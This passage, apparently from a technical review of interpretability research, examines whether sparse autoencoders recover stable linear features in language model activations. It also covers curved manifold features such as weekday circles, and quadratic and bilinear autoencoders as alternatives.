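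Alternatively, the true atoms may exist but training may not find them. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the best solutions recover the true features, while training can get stuck in worse solutions that show absorption. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) computes a sparse code for each activation separately instead of using a simple encoder, and gets more consistent dictionaries across seeds.

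Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this explanation on artificial data from a known dictionary. When they compared two standard SAEs on a given input, only 11% of the latents active in either SAE were active in both. With an improved SAE, which allowed negative latents and refined its code in several steps, this overlap was 99.7%. On activations from Pythia-160M, however, the overlap was 38% with the improved SAE, slightly below the standard one's 40%. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training, but activations that do not fit the sparse model could produce the same result.

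The 40% is also low given that matched atoms in the two standard SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. Two SAEs can thus have similar dictionaries and still represent the same input with different latents, so counts of matching atoms, including most of those above, can overstate how similar two SAEs' representations are.

### From embedding models to text generators

Embedding models may be an easy case for the theory. They produce one vector per text, and other programs compare these vectors with simple measures such as cosine similarity, which may encourage linear storage. A text generator produces a vector for every word or word fragment at every layer, and later layers can process these vectors nonlinearly. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions next on the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a text generator adds its output.

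Existing experiments on residual streams mostly vary the random seed. In the Pythia-70m SAEs of Lim and colleagues, 64% of latents recurred in both other runs with K = 64 active latents per input, 56% with K = 128 and only 3% with K = 256. The 3% figure is weaker evidence against sparse linear features than it seems, because the activations have only 512 dimensions. With K = 256, the restricted isometry condition would require every set of 512 atoms to be clearly independent, which is practically impossible with 8,192 atoms. The 64% and 56% figures may be somewhat inflated, because all runs saw the same data in the same order.

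Gerasimov and colleagues tested a case where the theory should fail by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned no features. Hardly any latents recurred across seeds, even though many still received high scores for their automatic descriptions. In the trained GPT-2, about half of the latents recurred in nearly every run. Training therefore gives the network some structure that SAEs find repeatedly. Recurrence alone does not show that this structure consists of separate linear features, since SAEs might also divide a curved manifold in much the same way each time. Peng and colleagues argue, conversely, that linear features that tend to be active together can produce the appearance of a curve.

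## The view that features are curved and linear dictionaries fragment them

A single direction works well for a property that is present to a greater or lesser degree. But many properties, such as dates, ages, temperatures and colours, have values with an order or a cycle. Days of the week fit on a circle, which keeps Sunday next to Monday instead of at the opposite end of a line. Several studies have found such curves in the activations of language models. If features are curved, an SAE may split one feature among many latents that can be interpreted only as a group.

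### Circular features in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features that need more than one direction. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that are independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, while two dog breeds would rarely be active together. A circle is irreducible. Its coordinates are uncorrelated, but they remain dependent however the circle is rotated. On a unit circle, for example, if the horizontal coordinate is 1, the vertical one must be 0.

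They grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time and examined the results with PCA. In three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each appeared in order around a circle. An automatic score for irreducibility ranked these groups 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

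To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. They then fitted a linear probe that maps the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. They moved this point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all questions. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new day's answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question about that day.

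This is strong evidence that the model uses the plane containing the circle. The feature is still linear in a broader sense, because it occupies a flat subspace and adds to the rest of the activation. Engels and colleagues therefore keep the superposition hypothesis but replace its single directions with small subspaces. Nonlinear compression could bring only a modest gain here, since replacing two coordinates with an angle saves one number per circle. Engels and colleagues also found few other interpretable features of this kind, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

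Other work suggests that curved features also occur outside calendars. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, developed a mathematical account of how distances along such a curve relate to similarities between the values it represents. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model represents character counts on curved manifolds, and families of sparse features divide each manifold into ranges. The paper compares these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location.

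### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise the linear representation hypothesis to curved features. In their model, an activation is a sum of points on a few manifolds,

h = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_s,

where each mᵢ lies on a different manifold and s is much smaller than the total number of manifolds. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this is the linear representation hypothesis again. They treat the model as a working assumption and do not claim that networks satisfy it exactly.

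Each manifold has an intrinsic dimension, and the smallest flat space that contains it has dimension k. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and k = 2, and a sphere has intrinsic dimension 2 and k = 3. An SAE's decoder is linear, so it needs at least k atoms to reconstruct the whole manifold exactly.

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold with precision ε if there is one fixed group of at most k atoms such that

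‖m − Σ zⱼ(m)aⱼ‖ ≤ ε for every point m on the manifold,

where the sum runs over the atoms aⱼ in the group and zⱼ(m) are their latents. The latents then change smoothly as the point moves, and plotting them against each other shows the shape of the manifold. No single latent is the feature, but a small and stable group of them is.

### Covering a circle with atoms

An SAE can also represent a manifold in other ways. For example, it can reproduce a unit circle exactly using four atoms of length one, pointing right, left, up and down, with at most two active at a time. A point at angle θ in the upper right quarter equals cos θ times the right atom plus sin θ times the up atom, and the other quarters work the same way with other pairs. The left and down atoms are necessary only because an SAE's latents cannot be negative. If they could be, two atoms would be enough, which is the number that the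 definition of capture allows.

Now allow only one active atom. If the nearest atom is at an angle φ from the point, the best latent is cos φ, and the squared error is sin²φ. With n evenly spaced atoms, φ varies between −π/n and π/n, so the average error is

1/2 − sin(2π/n) / (4π/n).

The total variance of the circle is 1, so this is also the share of variance that the reconstruction misses.

| Number of atoms | Variance missed, one active | Variance missed, two active | Average sum of latents, two active |
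|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 0 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 0 | 1.01 |

Doubling the number of atoms cuts the error with one active atom to roughly a quarter. A large linear dictionary can therefore describe each point nearly as compactly as the angle does, with one active latent instead of two. The last column shows that extra atoms can help even when the reconstruction is already perfect, because the standard SAE penalty is proportional to the sum of the latents, which falls as the atoms get closer together.

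The eight-atom code does well on describability, since a latent might mean "around Wednesday". It does worse on recurrence, because rotating all eight atoms by 10 degrees leaves the average error unchanged. Two training runs will therefore find the same plane but may settle on different atoms. This could explain why the unstable latents in GPT-2 span much the same subspace in every run. Steering is also awkward, because increasing one latent pushes the point outwards, off the circle, when the aim may be to move it along the circle to another day.

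### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE that reconstructs a manifold well also captures it. The manifold must lie in a flat space of dimension k, and k of the SAE's atoms must span exactly that space. The absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a sphere. If the SAE reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most λ, those k atoms capture the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

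The limit on similarity prevents other atoms from substituting for the chosen ones. The eight atoms on the circle violate it, because neighbours have a similarity of 0.71. The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right k atoms, so it does not show that training will produce such a dictionary. It also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised one that picks atoms one at a time and allows negative latents.

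When an SAE has more than k atoms for a manifold, it can assign them to different regions, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They distinguish two forms:

- In shattering, each atom covers its own stretch of the manifold with little overlap, like the eight atoms with one active.
- In dilution, many atoms overlap at every point and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, so no group of k atoms accounts for all of it. Sixteen atoms on the circle with four active at a time would be an example.

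All three regimes can have low reconstruction error, so the usual measure of an SAE's quality does not distinguish them. Dilution is the hardest to interpret, because a latent in that regime is neither a clean detector for one region nor a coordinate of the whole shape.

### A test with known shapes

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues generated artificial data from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, placed the 48 shapes at random orientations in 128 dimensions and scaled them to equal size. Each data point was the sum of random points on four of the shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25.

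For each shape, they chose the k atoms that best spanned its true contribution, set all other latents to zero and measured how much of the contribution the chosen atoms could reconstruct. With very few active latents, unrelated shapes shared atoms and each shape was shattered. With somewhat more, compact groups of atoms spanned the individual shapes. With many, they found dilution, in which redundant atoms were active at every point.

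The capture score peaked at about four active latents. The average shape spans 2.6 dimensions, so reproducing four shapes exactly would take about ten latents, and even the best SAEs in this test cannot have captured all four completely. The test was easier than a real network in one respect, because the flat spaces of the 48 shapes have 126 dimensions in total and so fit into 128 dimensions without superposition.

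### Tests on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues ran a more realistic test on activations from layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They filled templates such as "They are {age} years old" with different values and applied PCA to the activations at the last token. Days formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a bowl-like surface on which hue varies around the bowl and lightness varies outwards. Temperature, age, formality and sentence length each formed a line. One direction can represent a straight line, so whether these lines count against the linear representation hypothesis depends on how much they bend.

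To check that the model uses these shapes, they divided each concept into five to ten ranges of values, averaged the activations in each range and steered along straight lines between neighbouring averages. Moving along the temperature curve smoothly changed the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot", and colours and days behaved similarly. The positions therefore affect the output, but the smoothness does not establish a continuous curved feature. Moving from Wednesday's average to Thursday's would also change the output gradually if it weakened one linear feature and strengthened another.

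They then trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text: the standard type, which penalizes the size of the latents, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. These types differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity or order their latents. Each SAE had about 33,000 or 66,000 latents, and they analyzed only the SAEs that explained at least roughly 85% of the variance.

None of the SAE types typically captured the manifolds. On average, the reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as latents were added, well past the number of dimensions the manifold spans. Individual latents covered local stretches. On the years helix, some latents were active for years with the same last digit, while others responded to a particular decade. On the days circle, latents responded most strongly to particular days. The SAEs therefore preserved the shapes but spread each one over many partly redundant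 latents, as in dilution.

The atoms of different types of SAE matched only weakly, but Bhalla and colleagues found a strong match when they compared only how the latents varied along a particular manifold. This supports the explanation of instability from the circle example, in which training runs find the same shape but divide it differently. The test covered only a few concepts that the researchers had chosen in advance, so it does not show that most unstable latents come from manifolds.

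### Grouping latents by when they are active

If a feature is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find the group before interpreting it. Looking for latents with similar directions is an unreliable way to do this. On the circle, the eight atoms form a chain of similar neighbours, so the approach of Engels and colleagues would find them. It would miss the four atoms along the axes, which also represent the circle perfectly, because any two of them are perpendicular or opposite.

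Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct association between latents i and j once the model has taken all the others into account. It is zero exactly when the two are independent given the rest.

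Capture produces positive couplings, because the same latents are active together at every point. Shattering produces negative couplings, because a latent for Monday is inactive when the latent for Thursday is active. Dilution produces a mixture of both. The method groups latents by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign, so it can put the Monday and Thursday latents in the same group. Two unrelated rare latents are also seldom active together, but the h values already account for their rarity, so their coupling stays close to zero.

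The method recovered the groups in the artificial data, most clearly with about 8 to 16 active latents. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared it with four other similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three groups best. Cosine similarity between atoms and ordinary correlation between latents did not separate them. Nine latents are too few to tell how well the method works in general.

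Applied to a whole SAE with about 33,000 latents, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks how much measurement error or imprecision a scientific text describes. The researchers regard the method as a workaround because dilution produces mixed couplings that blur the groups. They would prefer methods that look for manifolds from the start.

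### Whether manifolds could take up most latents

Tiling could also crowd out other features. If adding latents to a common manifold keeps reducing the loss, an SAE may do this instead of representing rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of dividing up a budget. Feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and contributes a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents. Training minimises

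Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N,

where N is the size of the SAE.

One latent is enough to represent a feature that is simply present or absent, so if all features are like this, an SAE with N latents finds the N most common ones. For manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on a feature falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of latents representing it, and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that represent a new feature shrinks towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about six times as many features.

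A single manifold can cause the problem. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

The circle's error falls to a quarter when the number of atoms doubles, so its β is 2. For a manifold of intrinsic dimension D, tiled with one atom active at a time, β is about 2/D, because covering a manifold finely takes many more atoms in higher dimensions. With α = 0.5, β is below α only when D is more than four. In this model, calendar circles should therefore absorb a limited number of latents, while manifolds with more than four dimensions could absorb most of them.

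Michaud and colleagues also trained real SAEs on artificial manifolds. On a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until there were dozens. But when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile the manifold and the loss levelled off early. Real features may resemble this second case, because in the circular groups that Engels and colleagues found, the first principal component was usually an overall intensity, which changes the radius of the circle.

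Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to language models, because nobody knows α or β for a real network. The Llama results show that tiling happens in practice, but not that it uses a large share of the latents.

### How linear features can produce curves

Peng and colleagues use dates and colours to show that linear features can produce such curves. They took the 366 dates from January 1 to December 31 and selected 12 month-related latents from their largest Gemini SAE. PCA on the activations of these 12 latents alone showed a manifold like the one in the full embeddings. Eight colour latents also reproduced the manifold for 374 colours. Because the calculation left out the decoder, the shapes came entirely from the latents' activations, not from any similarity between their decoder directions.

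For example, suppose that each month's latent is strongest in the middle of its month and weakly active in the months on either side. Each latent is then correlated with its neighbours, and December's is correlated with January's. By symmetry, the leading principal components are typically a sine and a cosine of the date, so the plot shows a circle even if all 12 atoms are perpendicular. Without any overlap, the months would all be equally far apart, and nothing in the data would lead PCA to arrange them in a circle.

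The demonstration shows that a curved plot does not by itself refute the linear representation hypothesis. It is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because Peng and colleagues chose the latents and filtered the colours by exploratory inspection. An SAE that tiled a real circle would also produce the same overlapping pattern.

The two accounts make different predictions. If the months are separate linear features, their strengths should be able to vary separately, so that the activations fill flat regions. If the months instead lie on a circle, the date and perhaps an overall intensity determine all the latents together. Under the atomic theory, any small set of true atoms must also be linearly independent, so 12 month atoms would span 12 dimensions, whereas a flat circle spans two.

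Training larger SAEs would be another test. A fixed set of month atoms should reappear at every size, while a tiling should become finer, with the similarity between neighbouring atoms approaching 1. Michaud and colleagues measured the similarity between nearest atoms in SAEs for language and vision models and found some differences, but these did not settle the question. Peng and colleagues report the number of matching atoms between SAEs for whole dictionaries, but a count for each concept would be more informative here.

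### Whether the space between weekdays means anything

A continuous feature should also have meaningful values between the ones researchers sampled. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday on the circle and "very late on Monday" lay closer to Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more directly, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages.

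Moving the activation around this curve at layer 2 changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, had a smoother effect. Smooth steering in a late layer may therefore reflect a direct influence on the output probabilities more than a continuous feature. The model was least sensitive to small changes at layer 2 along seven spokes running outwards from the centre, one per day. Earlier studies had found that the activations a model normally produces tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so this result suggests that the model rarely produces activations in the gaps between the spokes.

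The time of day shifted the activations slightly around the ring, as Engels and colleagues had found, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large, and neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The model evidently stores the time of day mostly outside the ring. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour it predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the ring, based on the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

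Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either. Their activations stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the centre as the prompt became less certain. In about 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the context shifting all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

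These results fit a separate direction for each day better than a continuous ring, so they weaken the best-known example of a curved feature. But they do not fully match the linear account. If an uncertain prompt activated the Monday and Tuesday features at half strength each, their sum would lie between the two spokes, where Gupta and colleagues found few activations. Part of the sevenfold pattern in sensitivity also comes from the model's output probabilities for the names of the days, though some of the pattern remained after Gupta and colleagues removed these. Weekdays are also discrete, so values between them would be of little use to a model. The same tests on colour and temperature, which vary continuously, would give better evidence about whether curved features exist.

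## The view that quadratic features keep both curvature and readability

A linear dictionary may break a curved feature into many pieces, while a VAE could in principle keep it whole. But a VAE's encoder can compute almost any function of the activation, so its latents are hard to inspect. Such flexibility also undermines one test of whether a network follows a given algorithm, in which researchers look for a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can be any nonlinear function, then under mild conditions one exists for every algorithm and every network. In its experiments, such maps worked almost perfectly even for networks with random weights.

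On a third view, the trade-off between compression and interpretability comes from this lack of limits, and a small, explicit nonlinearity avoids most of it. Quadratic functions are the simplest candidate. They can follow some curves, and a table of coefficients describes each function completely. Adding two quadratic functions gives another quadratic function, whose coefficients are the sums of the original ones, so researchers can combine and compare latents without running any data through them. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) applied this idea to language models, and *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) developed it further.

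### How a bilinear autoencoder works

The simplest quadratic latent is the square of a projection, (w·h)², where h is the activation. A bilinear autoencoder uses a more general form, a weighted sum of products of two projections:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ (lⱼ·h)(rⱼ·h).

All latents share the vectors lⱼ and rⱼ, and the matrix C sets how much of each product goes into each latent. Multiplying everything out gives

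zᵢ = hᵀWᵢh,

where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix. Its diagonal contains the weights on the squares of the activation's entries, and the rest of it contains the weights on the products of different entries.

The decoder does not reconstruct h. It reconstructs H = hhᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of h, as

Ĥ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + z_kW_k.

The same matrix Wᵢ therefore defines both when latent i is active and what it adds to the reconstruction.

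With 1,024 entries in h, the table H has more than a million. A training batch of 8,192 activations would require 8.6 billion numbers. Expanding the squared error avoids this:

‖H − Ĥ‖² = ‖h‖⁴ − 2‖z‖² + zᵀKz.

Here Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of Wᵢ and Wⱼ, and the middle term follows because the inner product of Wᵢ and H is zᵢ. If the matrices have the form wᵢwᵢᵀ, then Kᵢⱼ is (wᵢ·wⱼ)², which is the kernel trick again. The loss depends only on the latents, the length of h and the table K, which is the same for every activation in the batch.

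Training also includes a sparsity penalty. For each latent, let u be the list of its values on a batch of n activations, minus an offset that the latent learns. The penalty is proportional to

(‖u‖₁/‖u‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1),

which is 0 if only one value differs from zero and 1 if all values are equally large. Multiplying u by ten does not change it, so it does not shrink latents the way the standard SAE penalty does. But it also does not set any values to exactly zero. Dooms and Gauderis looked at a latent that responded to possessive pronouns such as "their" and found that 99% of its values were below 0.00002, which is tiny but not zero.

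### The link to kernel PCA

The inner product of hhᵀ and ggᵀ is (h·g)², so H is the image of h in the kernel space of the degree-two polynomial kernel. A bilinear autoencoder is a linear autoencoder in that space. Kernel PCA with the same kernel also produces quadratic latents. Apart from centring, a component with weights α₁, …, αₙ on training activations h₁, …, hₙ equals

Σ αᵢ(hᵢ·h)² = hᵀ(Σ αᵢhᵢhᵢᵀ)h,

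so it has a matrix that one could read in the same way. Without the sparsity penalty and any limits on the matrices, the result of Baldi and Hornik for linear autoencoders would apply, and the latents would span the same subspace as kernel PCA without centring.

Kernel PCA needs a kernel matrix that would be unworkably large for millions of activations, while the bilinear autoencoder learns from small batches. The autoencoder's latents can overlap, and training pushes them to be sparse, whereas kernel PCA's components are perpendicular in kernel space and usually dense. Each kernel PCA component adds up contributions from all training points, so its matrix usually involves every direction, while a bilinear autoencoder can restrict each matrix to a few directions. Kernel PCA sorts its components by variance, but the standard bilinear autoencoder doesn't order its latents. Dooms and Gauderis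 trained an ordered variant by training the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on to reconstruct H as well as possible. It did better than the standard version when they kept only the first few latents, but worse when they kept all of them.

Both methods have a pre-image problem, because Ĥ is usually not the product table of any activation. For this kernel, the best pre-image is easy to find and equals √μ·v, where μ is the largest eigenvalue of Ĥ, assumed positive, and v is the matching unit eigenvector. But −√μ·v fits equally well, so choosing the sign requires other information.

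### Reading a shape from a matrix

Dooms and colleagues define the quadratic representation hypothesis as the claim that H is a sum of a few symmetric matrices, each scaled by its latent. They adopt it as a working assumption, much like the assumption of sparse linear features behind SAEs. In the stricter atomic version, every matrix has the form wwᵀ, while in the composite version each is a combination of a few such matrices from a shared list.

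The eigenvectors of a latent's matrix show which shapes it can detect. In two dimensions, let p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 be the coordinates along the two diagonals. All three matrices below have these diagonals as eigenvectors:

| Rows of W | Eigenvalues | Latent | Points where the latent equals 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4), (4, 4) | 8 and 0 | 8p² | two parallel lines at p = 1 and p = −1 |
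| (5, 3), (3, 5) | 8 and 2 | 8p² + 2q² | an ellipse that extends to 1 along p and 2 along q |
| (3, 5), (5, 3) | 8 and −2 | 8p² − 2q² | a hyperbola through p = 1 and p = −1 |

The top row of the table shows an atomic latent. In more dimensions, its lines become parallel planes with a flat slab between them. Composite latents can also produce ellipsoids and hyperboloids. For example, the hyperbola in the table belongs to a latent that is large when p is large and q is not. The unrestricted quadratic version allows any symmetric matrix, so it can produce any quadric surface centred on the origin. Surfaces centred elsewhere require linear terms.

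If the two eigenvalues are equal, the ellipse becomes a circle, as for the component that separates the two rings. A single composite latent can therefore respond equally to every point on a circle that an SAE might split among many latents. But the latent's value doesn't indicate where on the circle a point lies, so finding the position requires projecting the activation onto the two eigenvectors.

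Two linear latents are enough to reconstruct a circle if they can be negative, but reconstructing the products of its coordinates takes three quadratic latents, one for each distinct product. In general, K linear features that are active together can produce K(K + 1)/2 distinct products, or 528 for K = 32. So quadratic latents make some curves easier to detect, but they do not give a shorter code for activations that are sums of many features.

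The matrix also describes only the latent, not the shape of the data. A latent with elliptical contours could be responding to a ring, a few clusters or a shapeless cloud. To find out which, Dooms and colleagues use the weights to choose a subspace, spanned by the main eigenvectors, and plot actual activations in it. The eigenvectors can also be misleading, because they are always perpendicular even when the features are not. If a latent combines two equally weighted features at an angle of 60 degrees, its eigenvectors are the sum and difference of the two directions, and neither matches a feature. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) warns of this limitation for matrices with many important eigenvectors. That paper takes its matrices from the network's own layers, whereas a bilinear autoencoder is a separate model fitted to the activations.

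### Results on language models

Dooms and colleagues trained bilinear autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each took about 15 minutes to train on a consumer graphics card. They compared them with a TopK SAE with 32 active latents. The SAE reconstructs h instead of H, so they converted its error to an error on H, which roughly doubles it. The bilinear autoencoders had lower error in most layers. The results for Gemma-3-1B were similar. Both methods did much worse on Llama-3.2-1B, whose activations have twice as many entries.

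This comparison does not show better compression. The SAE described each activation with 32 numbers, while the bilinear autoencoder could use all 8,192 of its latents. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the largest latents in their earlier version, they needed more than 500 to match the reconstruction of the other bilinear autoencoders. The comparison also does not measure how the language model's output changes when a reconstruction replaces the original activation.

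Of the three versions, the quadratic had the lowest error and the atomic the highest. Dooms and colleagues take this as evidence of multi-dimensional structure, but the difference in error could simply reflect the number of free coefficients, since a composite latent combines about 16 products on average. The atomic latents were also less restricted in practice than in theory. They multiplied two different projections, so their matrices could have two eigenvectors with eigenvalues of opposite sign.

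In layer 18, five eigenvectors captured most composite latents well. Many latents were close to one-dimensional, with a long tail of higher-dimensional ones. The unrestricted quadratic latents, however, mostly used all available dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore depends heavily on the constraint, so it is hard to say how many the network's own features have.

The autoencoders agreed much more closely overall than latent by latent. Dooms and colleagues compared versions that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. When the penalties were similar, the versions' overall effects on the products agreed by more than 90%, but their individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%. Across the atomic, composite and quadratic versions, individual latents agreed even less, while overall agreement remained high.

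The overall agreement is less surprising given the link to linear autoencoders, whose reconstruction error also determines the subspace but not the individual latents. The low scores for individual latents may partly reflect overlaps between latents. On a similar measure in the earlier version, an autoencoder matched with itself scored only 65% to 80% because of such overlaps. Even so, these figures are not evidence that quadratic latents recur more reliably than SAE latents.

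Dooms and colleagues respond that finding the true decomposition matters less than finding an interpretable one. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) suggests judging explanations by their description length, which is easier to define for polynomials than for most nonlinear functions.

### Signs, examples and causal effects

Like the kernel components of the two rings, a quadratic latent has the same value for h and −h. This helps if a network uses both ends of a direction for the same concept, because an SAE would need two latents for it. But it is a serious problem if the two ends represent different concepts. In the earlier example of two features that share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, squaring removes the sign that a ReLU would use to separate them.

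The problem may be less severe for real activations. If the projection l·h is nearly the same for all activations, then (l·h)(r·h) is close to a constant times r·h, and the latent keeps the sign of r·h, which an atomic latent of the form (w·h)² cannot do.

Dooms and colleagues also prove that quadratic latents are far more selective than linear ones, but their proof applies the same threshold to a number and its square. For random activations of length one with 1,024 entries, a squared projection exceeds 1/2 about 10⁵⁶ times less often than the projection itself does, because the square exceeds 1/2 only when the projection is above about 0.71 in size, a much stricter condition. With equivalent thresholds, the quadratic latent would be active twice as often as the linear one, because it responds to both signs.

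The examples are suggestive but carefully chosen. Dooms and Gauderis spent about an hour selecting the ones in their main figure, which include a circle for the first digits of a year. They had inspected about 50 candidates and found nonlinear structure in roughly half, but they had picked those candidates for strong interactions between latents. The later paper also shows three hand-picked latents, one each for years, references to the United States, and phrases such as "for example".

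An appendix shows six "random" latents, which are actually the first six by number after the researchers left out two that were active on most inputs. Two are mainly linear and the other four consist of clusters, so none is a clear example of a smooth curve. The first four latents of the earlier version look similar. One responds both to words like "world" and "global" and to words like "believe" and "feel", apparently because the two groups happen to share a subspace. Dooms and colleagues have published a viewer for all 8,192 composite latents of one autoencoder, which allows a fairer check. But the viewer's short labels for the most important latents come from a language model, and nobody has scored them.

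The weights cannot show whether the language model uses a latent. Dooms and colleagues leave causal tests, which will need good controls, to future work. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps make this more likely.

### Other ways to limit the nonlinearity

Another option puts the quadratic terms in the decoder. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual SAE encoder but lets the decoder add contributions from pairs and triples of active latents. Latents for "star" and "coffee" could then jointly represent "Starbucks", which might otherwise need its own latent. Across four language models, the best single latent for a classification task gained about 8 points in F1, a measure of accuracy, with similar reconstruction error. On Gemma-2-2B, the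 largest of the four, the gain was only 1 to 5 points.

The pairs are harder to interpret. When a language model rated 70,000 of them, 12% scored above 0.9 for matching the combined meaning of their two latents. Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 towards 27 combined concepts and did better than with a standard SAE on 21. They steered by adding the two latents' linear atoms, so the result shows that training with quadratic terms improved those atoms, but it doesn't test the quadratic terms directly.

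*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses even less nonlinearity. Its block-sparse featurizers divide the latents into small blocks and, in two of the three variants, keep only the few blocks with the largest norms. Within an active block, the latents can take any positive or negative values, and the decoder is linear. The squared norm of a block is a sum of squared projections (apart from any offsets), so it works like a composite latent that detects whether a feature is present. The latents inside the block also keep the position and sign that a single quadratic latent loses.

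On artificial data made by summing known manifolds, a single block explained 93% to 97% of its manifold's variance on average, compared with 53% for a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues then applied the method to DINOv3, a vision model, and counted the bits needed to describe each activation at a fixed accuracy. Blocks of two to four latents needed fewer bits than single latents at every dictionary size and sparsity they report. When they allowed blocks of up to 16 latents, the average block used only about three dimensions.

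This is better evidence for multi-dimensional features than the quadratic latents provide, because the number of dimensions levelled off without an imposed limit. But the evidence comes from images, and Fel and colleagues suggest that the three dimensions may reflect the spatial nature of visual tasks.

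## Does kernel PCA work on network activations?

A bilinear autoencoder works in the same kernel space as kernel PCA with a degree-two kernel. Researchers have also applied kernel PCA directly to networks to measure how well each layer represents a task, explain what attention layers compute, and steer language models. None of these uses requires interpreting the components, so they test kernel PCA's usefulness more than its interpretability.

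### Measuring a layer by counting components

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, wanted to know what each layer of an image classifier contributes. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Run labelled images through the trained network and record the activations at one layer.
2. Compute the kernel matrix of these activations with a Gaussian kernel.
3. Keep the d leading components, which gives each image a code of d numbers.
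4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the code, and record its error e(d).
5. Repeat for other values of d and for the other layers. For each d, use whichever of three kernel widths gives the lowest error.

They treated d as a measure of how complicated the classifier is. A layer represents the task well if e(d) is low when d is small. For example, a straight line through the first two Gaussian components separated the two noisy rings described earlier. If a layer replaced each point with its distance from the centre, the rings would become two clusters on a line, and one component would be enough. The drop in d from two to one would show that the layer had made the task simpler, at least for a Gaussian kernel.

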